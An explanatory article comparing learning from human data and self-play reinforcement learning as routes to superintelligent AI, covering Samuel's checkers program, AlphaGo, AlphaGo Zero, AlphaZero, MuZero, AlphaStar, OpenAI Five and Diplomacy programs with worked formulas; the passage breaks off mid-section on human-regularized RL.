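# Routes to superintelligent AI: self-play reinforcement learning and learning from human data

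## Two sources of training signal: human records and self-generated experience

A machine-learning system improves by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to a signal about what it should have done. In systems that rival or surpass human experts, most of that signal has come from two sources. The first is human data, which includes text, code, game records, proofs and demonstrations. The second is the system's own experience of what happens when it acts. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned only from games it played against itself and became stronger than any human player. The language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents learned first from human text and then from reward. Researchers disagree about which source could lead to superintelligence, partly because they use terms loosely.

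### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a large body of data. For a language model the pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text runs "Each player starts a game of checkers with twelve", and the model gives "pieces" a probability of 0.5, gives "men" 0.25 and spreads the remaining quarter over everything else. The person who wrote the text in fact wrote "men". The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token:

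loss = −ln p(true token) = −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39

If the writer had used "pieces", the loss would have been 0.69. The loss is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and 6.9 when it gives it a probability of one in a thousand, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make "men" more likely after those words, and moves on to the next token.

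The average of this loss over text the model has not seen is its log-perplexity, or cross-entropy, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. An average loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better predictor can also be used to store the same text in less space, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. In the example, "men" takes two bits.

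A base model is a model that has finished pretraining and had no further training. If its data came from people, it has learned to imitate them, that is, to reproduce what they did in the situations they faced. Imitation also works on Go records, with an expert's next move in place of the next word. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on learning from reward, treats this kind of training as a form of supervised learning, where each example pairs a situation with a label giving the correct response. Ordinary text needs no separate labelling because the next word is the label.

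The loss measures how closely the model's predictions match the human records, not whether a statement is true or a move helps win the game. If a set of game records includes weak players, the model with the lowest loss reproduces their blunders as often as they made them. A model trained this way can still cover a broader range of knowledge than any of its sources, since no single author knew everything in the corpus.

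### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Nobody tells the learner which action was correct. Sutton and Barto single out trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the method's two most important features. Both appear in a board game, where an action is a move and an episode is one whole game. The policy, here a neural network, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action *a* in each situation *s*. The reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other point, so sixty moves can yield a single nonzero reward that doesn't show which move mattered. The learner must also keep trying moves it has neglected, or it will never find out whether they are better.

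A language model already fits this description. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, the episode is a complete answer, and the reward might be 1 if the answer is right. Developers can therefore pretrain a network as a predictor and then continue training it as a policy.

The simplest forms of the two training rules look much alike:

pretraining: change in weights ∝ ∇ ln p(token that a person wrote)

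RL: change in weights ∝ G × ∇ ln π(action that the system took)

Here ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make that token or action more probable, and G is the reward that followed in the episode. The RL update differs from the pretraining update in only two ways. The system chose the token or action itself, rather than a person, and the reward determines how far its probability is pushed up or down, whereas pretraining always pushes it up.

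If every attempt earns zero reward, G is zero and the weights don't change. If a question's only acceptable answer is 20 tokens long, a model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about a one in 10⁹⁴ chance of producing it, so in practice it will never earn a reward. A pretrained model that answers correctly once in a hundred attempts will soon earn rewards it can learn from.

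### Self-play, and a checkers program of 1959

Self-play can avoid this difficulty in games. If a beginner plays against a copy of itself, one usually wins, however badly both play, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) characterises self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves.

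Other authors use "self-play" more loosely. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural tree-search methods outside games, notes that the term seems to have no standard definition and that many papers apply it to single-player problems, sometimes without any contest between versions of a policy. The review reserves "self-play" for settings with several players and uses "self-competition" for a single system measured against an earlier version of itself. A definition that covers recent work on language models has to be somewhat wider: self-play is RL in which the system's opponent or task-setter is a copy of the system or trains alongside it.

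Plenty of RL is not self-play, even on that wider definition. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) counts playing Atari video games, manipulating a Rubik's cube and cooling data centres among the achievements of RL. None of these tasks involves an opponent, and neither does training a language model by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests.

Self-play goes back to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote for the IBM 704 computer and described in 1959. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it found there, and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. The score was a weighted sum of a fixed term for the advantage in pieces and sixteen terms drawn from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. The program learned which terms from the list to use and how much weight to give them.

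To find the weights, Samuel had the program act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha revised its weights after each move. Alpha compared the score it had given the board one move earlier with the score it got by looking ahead from the new position. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, and Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had favored the position. In 1988, Sutton called this the earliest and best-known use of temporal-difference learning, which uses later predictions to correct earlier ones. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. When Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and usually after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to escape a local maximum.

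Samuel concluded that a computer needed only eight to ten hours of machine time to learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, though it was not a master. His 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that the program played much better but still could not outplay masters. One improvement it described was a better procedure for learning from "book" games, which are records of human play.

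Samuel's 1959 program generated its own games, but its standard of success came from Samuel and the rules of checkers. He deliberately withheld standard openings and other human playing techniques. However, he wrote the list of terms, some of them loosely related to concepts that expert players use, and he fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term. He observed that with the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

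### Who supplies the examples, and who judges them

Samuel's program shows why "human data or experience?" is two questions whose answers can vary independently: where the training examples come from, and who or what decides whether they are any good.

| | People judge | A program judges |
|---|---|---|
| **People supply the examples** | A model learns to match text that people wrote and chose to publish | Developers collect human-written code, discard whatever fails its tests and train a model on the rest |
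| **The system supplies the examples** | Human raters compare a model's answers, and the preferred answer earns reward | A proof checker rewards valid proofs; the rules of Go settle a game of self-play |

The programs in the right-hand column are verifiers, which decide whether a result is right. Rewards that come from a verifier are called verifiable rewards. Verifiers differ in how much they can check. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game. A proof checker establishes that each step follows from the ones before, but somebody still has to choose a statement worth proving. Software tests cover only the cases their author thought of, so a faulty program can pass. All of these still rely on human judgement, but people exercise it before the system produces anything, by writing the rules, the checker and usually the tests.

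A model that writes its own answers and earns reward from human raters can produce something no person has written, but if the raters fail to see its merit, the answer earns nothing and the model learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton make this complaint about what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. They accept human feedback that reports those consequences. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good gives what they call a grounded reward, a signal from the environment that the agent acted on. An expert who only rates the recipe on paper does not give a grounded reward. In a footnote, they add that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

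A single system can also use the two sources in sequence. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language, started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians. By Silver and Sutton's account, it then generated a hundred million more, using a proof checker to verify its attempts. It therefore produced 99.9 per cent of the proofs itself, but the human share looks much larger if we consider what it needed in order to begin. A language model that learned English and mathematics from people and now earns reward from a proof checker also mixes the two sources, so calling it simply "trained on human data" or "trained by RL" omits part of its training. Only a system that starts with random weights and never trains on human data avoids this ambiguity.

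### What counts as superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans, or large groups of them, in nearly every field. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) exclude AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, because it was superhuman in only one domain. They set a high bar and have in mind a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They would place a system that only equalled human experts across a broad set of tasks somewhere between human-level AI and full superintelligence.

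A superhuman Go program is evidence that its training method works for Go, but the method may or may not extend to medicine, law or engineering, where no fixed rules determine whether a result is a success.

### The dispute

One side holds that human data limits a system to what people already know. Silver and Sutton argue that imitation alone has not produced superhuman intelligence across many important subjects and probably cannot, because new theorems and technologies lie outside any existing record. The other side holds that a system needs general knowledge from human data before it can learn much from reward, since a system that almost never finds a right answer has almost nothing to reinforce. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also treats prediction as central, holding that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that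 comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Both sides can accept a system that uses both sources, since Silver and Sutton object to imitation on its own, and Pachocki's claim is about prediction, which does not strictly require a corpus written by people. They disagree about what reward contributes to such a system, particularly whether it creates abilities the predictor lacked or mainly brings out abilities the predictor had already learned.

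## Go with and without human games: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go allows an unusually direct comparison of learning from human games and learning from self-play, because DeepMind built superhuman programs with and without human games within about two years. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, while AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play. DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games as a control, and comparing the two networks holds most other factors fixed.

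In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. No computer can examine that many sequences. A program can reduce the search by considering only promising moves, and by stopping before the end of the game and estimating who is ahead. Both shortcuts require good judgement of positions, and until 2015 the best programs judged positions only well enough to play like strong amateurs.

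### AlphaGo: imitation first, then self-play

The AlphaGo team first trained a 13-layer policy network to imitate human players, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on the online server KGS. They used the same training rule that is used to teach models to predict text. On positions it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with a previous best of 44.4 per cent.

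The team then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy of the network. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting too closely to a single opponent. After each game, training made all of the copy's moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The improved network beat the original, which had been trained only by imitation, in more than 80 per cent of games. Without look-ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. The best previous network trained only by imitation had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

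AlphaGo started from human games, but its value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, learned from self-play. The human data contained too few games. Its 30 million positions came with only 160,000 results, since every position in a game shares the same winner, and a network trained on them largely memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the improved policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. A network trained on these positions had almost equal errors, 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

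During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations one at a time and returns more often to moves that have turned out well. The policy network suggested moves to explore. To evaluate each new position, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a much cruder policy quickly played the game to its end.

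The human-trained policy was better at suggesting moves for AlphaGo's search than the stronger self-play policy. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. A search gains little from a policy that strongly favors one move, so the human games gave AlphaGo a variety of moves that self-play had partly removed.

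AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, in Seoul, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. The team had trained the Seoul version's value network on fast games played by the whole program, including its search. They had repeated this process several times, an idea that AlphaGo Zero took much further.

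### AlphaGo Zero: learning from its own search

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that has two outputs. The first is a probability *p* for each move. The second is a value *v* between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will lose or win. They also dropped the rollouts. Training repeated four steps:

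1. **Search.** In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations, using the current network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. It records how often the search tried each move.
2. **Play.** It chooses a move according to those counts, then searches again for the other side. This continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. **Train.** For every position in recent games, training moves *p* towards the search's move counts and *v* towards the final result.
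4. **Test.** The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over and generates the next games.

Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. At every step it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

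Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move. P(a) is the probability that the network initially assigned to the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high initial probability but that the search has hardly explored. The bonus shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the choice of move gradually depends more on the average value and less on the initial probability.

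A small example shows how this can correct the network. Suppose there are only two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, so on its own it would usually play A. But every position the search reaches through A has a value of −0.2 for the player choosing, and every position it reaches through B has a value of 0.4. Let *c* be 1.25, let Q be zero for a move the search has not tried, and let the higher first probability break the initial tie. Ten simulations then go as follows:

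| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.375 | B |
| 3 | 0.419 | 0.665 | B |
| 4 | 0.558 | 0.617 | B |
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.588 | A |
| 6 | 0.452 | 0.610 | B |
| 7 | 0.514 | 0.584 | B |
| 8 | 0.572 | 0.565 | A |
| 9 | 0.419 | 0.577 | B |
| 10 | 0.456 | 0.561 | B |

In the second simulation, for instance, A scores −0.2 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.238, and B scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.375. After ten simulations the search has tried A three times and B seven times, reversing the network's initial probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

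Those shares, written π, become the target for training. The loss for one position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The last term discourages very large weights, where θ stands for the weights and *k* is a small constant. If the network valued the example position at 0.2 and the player won, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The middle term is 0.95 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.61 if the network learned to match the search's probabilities.

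The middle term is the loss used in pretraining, with the move probabilities from the search in place of a human's choice. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned its moves by imitation, but it imitated its own network combined with search, which is a stronger player than the network alone. Once the network has been trained on the search results, the next search starts from a better guess and can find even better moves.

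AlphaGo Zero used the same network for both the first guess and the evaluations, and it could still improve because the rules of Go supplied information from outside the network. The rules determine the winner of every finished game and of any simulation that reaches the end of a game. The network can first learn to judge positions near the end, the search can use those judgements to choose better moves a little earlier, and the improvement can spread back towards the opening. Samuel's checkers program had used look-ahead to correct its scores, and AlphaGo Zero used it to correct its choice of moves as well.

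Search also eases the problem of delayed reward. During self-play, the first AlphaGo's policy learned only from the result of each game, while search gave AlphaGo Zero's policy a separate target for each position. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, contrasts this with simple RL on language models, where one reward may have to account for more than 100,000 tokens.

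### What happened without the human games

The first full run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. At about 68,000 games an hour, AlphaGo Zero generated as many games as the whole KGS collection in under two and a half hours. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, a speed people still cite in arguments about AI timelines. After 72 hours, the team played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

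A second run used a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

The more famous 100–0 score is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the programs also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues tested the network designs separately, on the same set of games, the newer type of layer improved playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four, and one with a 1,200-point lead wins about 999 in 1,000. If those gains carried over to the match, the better network design alone could have produced a nearly perfect score.

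The match against Master is a closer comparison, because Master had the same type of network and the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. But Master's training started with human games, and it kept the older program's rollouts and handcrafted features, which are board descriptions designed by people. The match suggests that these differences together gave Master no lasting advantage and may have weakened its play, but it can't separate their effects.

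The control experiment was a closer comparison. The team trained the network design from the three-day run to predict the moves in the KGS games, and gave it the same kind of search. This human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network still predicted human moves better. On a separate set of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero after three days and 51.3 per cent for the larger version after 40 days. Predicting experts' moves and beating experts were therefore different skills, but they overlapped enough for AlphaGo Zero to match professionals' moves about half the time without having seen their games.

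The control compares a fixed collection of human games with a supply of self-play games that kept growing and improving, so it only shows what happens when a system imitates and never goes on to learn from reward. Master did both, and it was already far beyond human level. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained the new program's strength by saying that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", but Master had also escaped those limits. In Go, human games limited a network that only copied them, but were a useful, though unnecessary, starting point for a network that went on to self-play.

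Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result to suggest that AI systems based on RL can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise. That is a fair reading of the control, but less fair for the 89–11 match, because both programs in the match relied on RL.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, but in a different order from human learners. After three hours of training, it played greedily to capture stones, like a beginner. By 19 hours, its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It found corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later more often played variations that were new to them. It learned ladders late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things a human beginner learns.

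The fully trained AlphaGo Zero still relied heavily on search. In a tournament among the programs, it had a rating of 5,185, and Master had 4,858. Its network playing without search had only 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. The network had learned a great deal from 29 million games, but a few seconds of search per move raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

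### Beyond Go: AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero had some built-in help from a network shaped to fit a square grid and from training that exploited the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forwards and castling differs on the two sides. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a more general program, AlphaZero, which therefore did not exploit symmetry. The researchers trained it separately on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost identical settings for all three.

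In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90, drew two and lost eight against the champion shogi program Elmo, and at Go it won 60 and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Stockfish evaluated positions with a function that experts had designed and tuned. It examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000 and used its network to select the most promising ones. During training, AlphaZero discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings on its own. DeepMind researchers later taught some of its ideas to grandmasters.

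AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games. That is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

AlphaZero still used the rules in its search to work out the effect of each move it considered. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in its search with a learned model. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers change after a move. The numbers only have to support good predictions of the reward, the best next move and the eventual result, so they need not describe the actual board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record average score across 57 Atari video games,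 which AlphaZero's design could not handle because they have one player and award points along the way.

MuZero learned the rules well enough to plan with them, but it did so by playing enormous numbers of real games, in which the actual rules still determined the legal moves, the consequences and the winner. Its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play. Planning also helped less in Atari than in Go, where MuZero kept improving when it searched for up to 100 times as long as it had in training. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that this was because its learned model of the Atari games was less accurate.

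### Why beating itself made the program better

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero's method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position and one player's gain is the other's loss. Go also has other helpful properties.

The rules of Go are exact, so the program can look 20 moves ahead without any error about what the board would look like. Simulating these moves requires only computation, and the three-day run involved about a trillion simulations, assuming roughly 150 moves a game. Every game also ends with an unambiguous result, which provides a correct label that nobody has to supply. To ensure this, the team trained the program with stricter scoring rules that a computer can always apply, because human scoring systems are not well defined when players stop before settling the boundaries between their territories.

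The players' opposed interests are what make self-play a test as well as a source of data. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, every position *s* has one correct value, the result if both sides play perfectly:

v*(s) = the maximum over moves of −v*(position after the move)

The minus sign is needed because a position that is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player who moved. If a program has a weakness that its copy can find, the copy wins by exploiting it, and training then corrects the weakness. Two copies with shared interests would not gain by exploiting each other's weaknesses, and they could both score well by using conventions that work only between them.

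Opposed interests alone don't guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can keep beating its previous self by switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never get better. The first AlphaGo guarded against such cycling by drawing its opponents from a pool of earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero showed no sign of cycling, and AlphaZero played its latest network against itself.

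Self-play can still make a program look stronger than it is. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when they calculated the programs' ratings, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo would have been unrealistically high. A program also learns to handle only the kinds of opponent it meets, and researchers have since found strategies that beat superhuman Go programs.

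Few problems outside games meet all of these conditions. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Each of these has a measurable goal, but the simulators only approximate nature, and a program that searches hard against an inaccurate simulator is liable to exploit its errors. Learning the rules from experience, as MuZero did, requires a great deal of experience. A hospital can't try five million treatments to learn how a disease behaves, and doctors and patients may disagree about which outcome counts as success. Most jobs also have no opponent whose interests are exactly opposed to the worker's.

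Theorem proving and programming share more of Go's advantages, since attempts take few resources and verifiers can check them. But neither field provides a well-matched opponent, so developers need another way to find problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the system.

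## StarCraft and Diplomacy: games in which self-play needed human data

StarCraft II and Diplomacy each lack something that made self-play work so well in Go. StarCraft has two players with opposed interests, as Go does, but neither sees the whole map and both have far more choices. Diplomacy has seven players, and none of them gets far without help from rivals. DeepMind's StarCraft program and Meta's best Diplomacy programs relied on records of human play, for different reasons. In StarCraft, the program learned strategies from human games that it would almost never have found by trial and error. In Diplomacy, there are many workable ways to cooperate, and the programs needed human games to learn which ones people use. A program can't discover that by playing against itself, however long it trains.

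### AlphaStar: finding strategies worth learning

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, chose from roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why trial and error struggles in StarCraft II. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units might do better with aircraft, but only after it has learned a precise sequence of thousands of steps for building and using them. Until then, each attempt to use aircraft lowers its chance of winning, so RL pushes it back towards ground units.

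The team therefore began by training a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 per cent of players, then refined it on 16,000 wins by very strong players. Through imitation alone, the network ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

AlphaStar continued to learn from human data during RL. Training penalised it when its action probabilities departed from the imitator's. In some games, AlphaStar also received a small extra reward for following a strategy from a randomly chosen human game, such as the order in which the player constructed the first buildings. This kept less common strategies in use long enough for AlphaStar to learn to play them well.

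To measure what each use of human data added, the team ran a simplified test with one map and one match-up:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" computer opponent scores 418, so the program without human data, at 149, was very weak. This is only weak evidence of what self-play could do with more time, because each test amounted to two or three days of training at the full system's speed, and the full run lasted 44 days. Starting RL from a program trained on human play raised the rating to 1,020, even without the penalty. But that was only 84 points above imitation alone, and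 the penalty added another 380. RL improved little on imitation until the penalty kept the program from drifting away from human play.

### Why plain self-play goes round in circles

In StarCraft, self-play can also get stuck in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, a problem that AlphaGo Zero happened to avoid. An early attack may beat a player who spends everything on the economy, a strong defence may beat the early attack, and the economy-focused player may outgrow the defender. A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies without improving.

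One remedy is to train against all earlier versions equally often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies learned this way approaches one that no opponent can exploit. But the program then wastes most of its games on old versions it beats every time. Vinyals and colleagues instead chose opponents according to how much trouble they caused:

chance of facing opponent B ∝ (1 − probability of beating B)ᵖ

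The exponent *p* sets how strongly the choice favors hard opponents. With *p* = 2, a program that beats three earlier versions of itself in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games would meet them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games, respectively.

This rule was part of a larger scheme that the team called a league. The league had three main agents, one for each playable race, which trained against themselves, earlier players and strategies they could no longer beat. Three "main exploiters" trained mostly to defeat the main agents, and six "league exploiters" searched for strategies that would beat every player in the league. An exploiter didn't have to be good in general, because a single trick that beat a main agent exposed a weakness for that agent to fix. The league regularly saved frozen copies of all twelve agents, and by the end it held almost 900 players.

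Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving an exploiter among the saved players of one race, but only about 200 among main agents alone. In the simplified test, plain self-play produced a program almost as strong on average as one that also faced earlier versions, with ratings of 1,519 and 1,540. But it was much more prone to forgetting how to beat its past versions. Its win rate against the hardest one averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the methods that kept old opponents in training. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

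With each of the three races, the final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of players on the official European server. This level is elite but not superhuman. Its best rating, 6,275, was slightly below that of Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the AlphaStar team.

### OpenAI Five: human knowledge without human games

OpenAI trained a system to play Dota 2, a game of similar difficulty, with almost no human records. Two teams of five "heroes" fight to destroy a structure in each other's base, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, OpenAI Five, which began with random weights and played 80 per cent of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. In April 2019, after about 45,000 years of play in ten months by OpenAI's estimate (OpenAI,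 2019), it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, although its opponents abandoned more than 40 per cent of the games it won.

The developers used their own knowledge of Dota to set the rewards at the start. A win was worth 5 points, but a hero also earned 0.006 for each unit of gold and lost 1 for dying, and the whole team earned between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower. A beginner that never wins can still learn from these rewards to collect gold and avoid dying. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning and losing, the program learned much more slowly than with the detailed reward, but it still reached a skill rating of 155. A simple hand-written program was rated about 100, and the version that beat the champions was rated 254. On this scale, a lead of about 8 points means winning four games in five.

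Hand-written rules also decided which items the heroes bought, and the system could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The developers made only one minor use of human game data, which was to vary the training games by sometimes swapping in items that people usually buy for a given hero.

OpenAI Five suggests that a program can find good strategies in a very large space without imitating people, if its designers can reward the intermediate steps and run enough games. Dota has ten heroes but only two sides, and teammates share what they see. Each team therefore acts much like a single player, so the theory that favors self-play in Go still applies.

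### Diplomacy: many conventions, and no way to guess the human one

Diplomacy's board is a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. On each turn, all seven players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including a rival's. Since attacks often need support, players have to form alliances, although only one of them can win outright. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66, 23 and 11 per cent. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3 per cent.

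In standard Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn. Researchers first worked on "no-press" Diplomacy, which forbids messages, and most of them started from human games. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presented DipNet, a program trained on more than 150,000 human games and then through self-play.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA used one network to propose a short list for each player and another to estimate how good the resulting positions were. It then searched the listed orders for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It also tried small changes to the best orders, in case the list had missed better ones. Both networks then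 learned from the result, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search.

In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78 per cent against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. The size of the game was therefore not the obstacle. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one program among six copies of another:

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Its score |
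|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below an equal share when it played among copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, and SearchBot did even worse among copies of DORA. Each program played well among copies of itself, so neither was simply better.

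Suppose France and Germany both want to drive a third player out of a province in Diplomacy. France can attack with German support, or Germany can attack with French support. Either plan works, but if both attack or both offer support, nothing happens. Success is worth 1 to each of them and failure 0. Both plans are equilibria, because a player who departs from the agreed one gets 0. Self-play will settle on whichever plan became more common early in training, perhaps by chance. If people always use the other plan, a program that scored 1 with its copies will score 0 with people. A game with ten independent choices of this kind has 1,024 possible sets of conventions, and the rules don't specify which set people follow.

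This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum average result against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. The rows for the two DORA runs are the best evidence that conventions were the problem in Diplomacy. The runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet they could not work with each other.

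### A penalty for departing from human play

The following year, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but changed what each player was trying to maximise:

utility = expected score − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here π is the program's policy and τ is a model of human play, trained by imitation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

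D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / τ(a)]

It is zero when the two policies match and grows as the program favors orders that people rarely give. The constant λ sets the price of departing from human play. If Q(a) is the expected score of order *a*, given what the other players are likely to do, the policy with the highest utility is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

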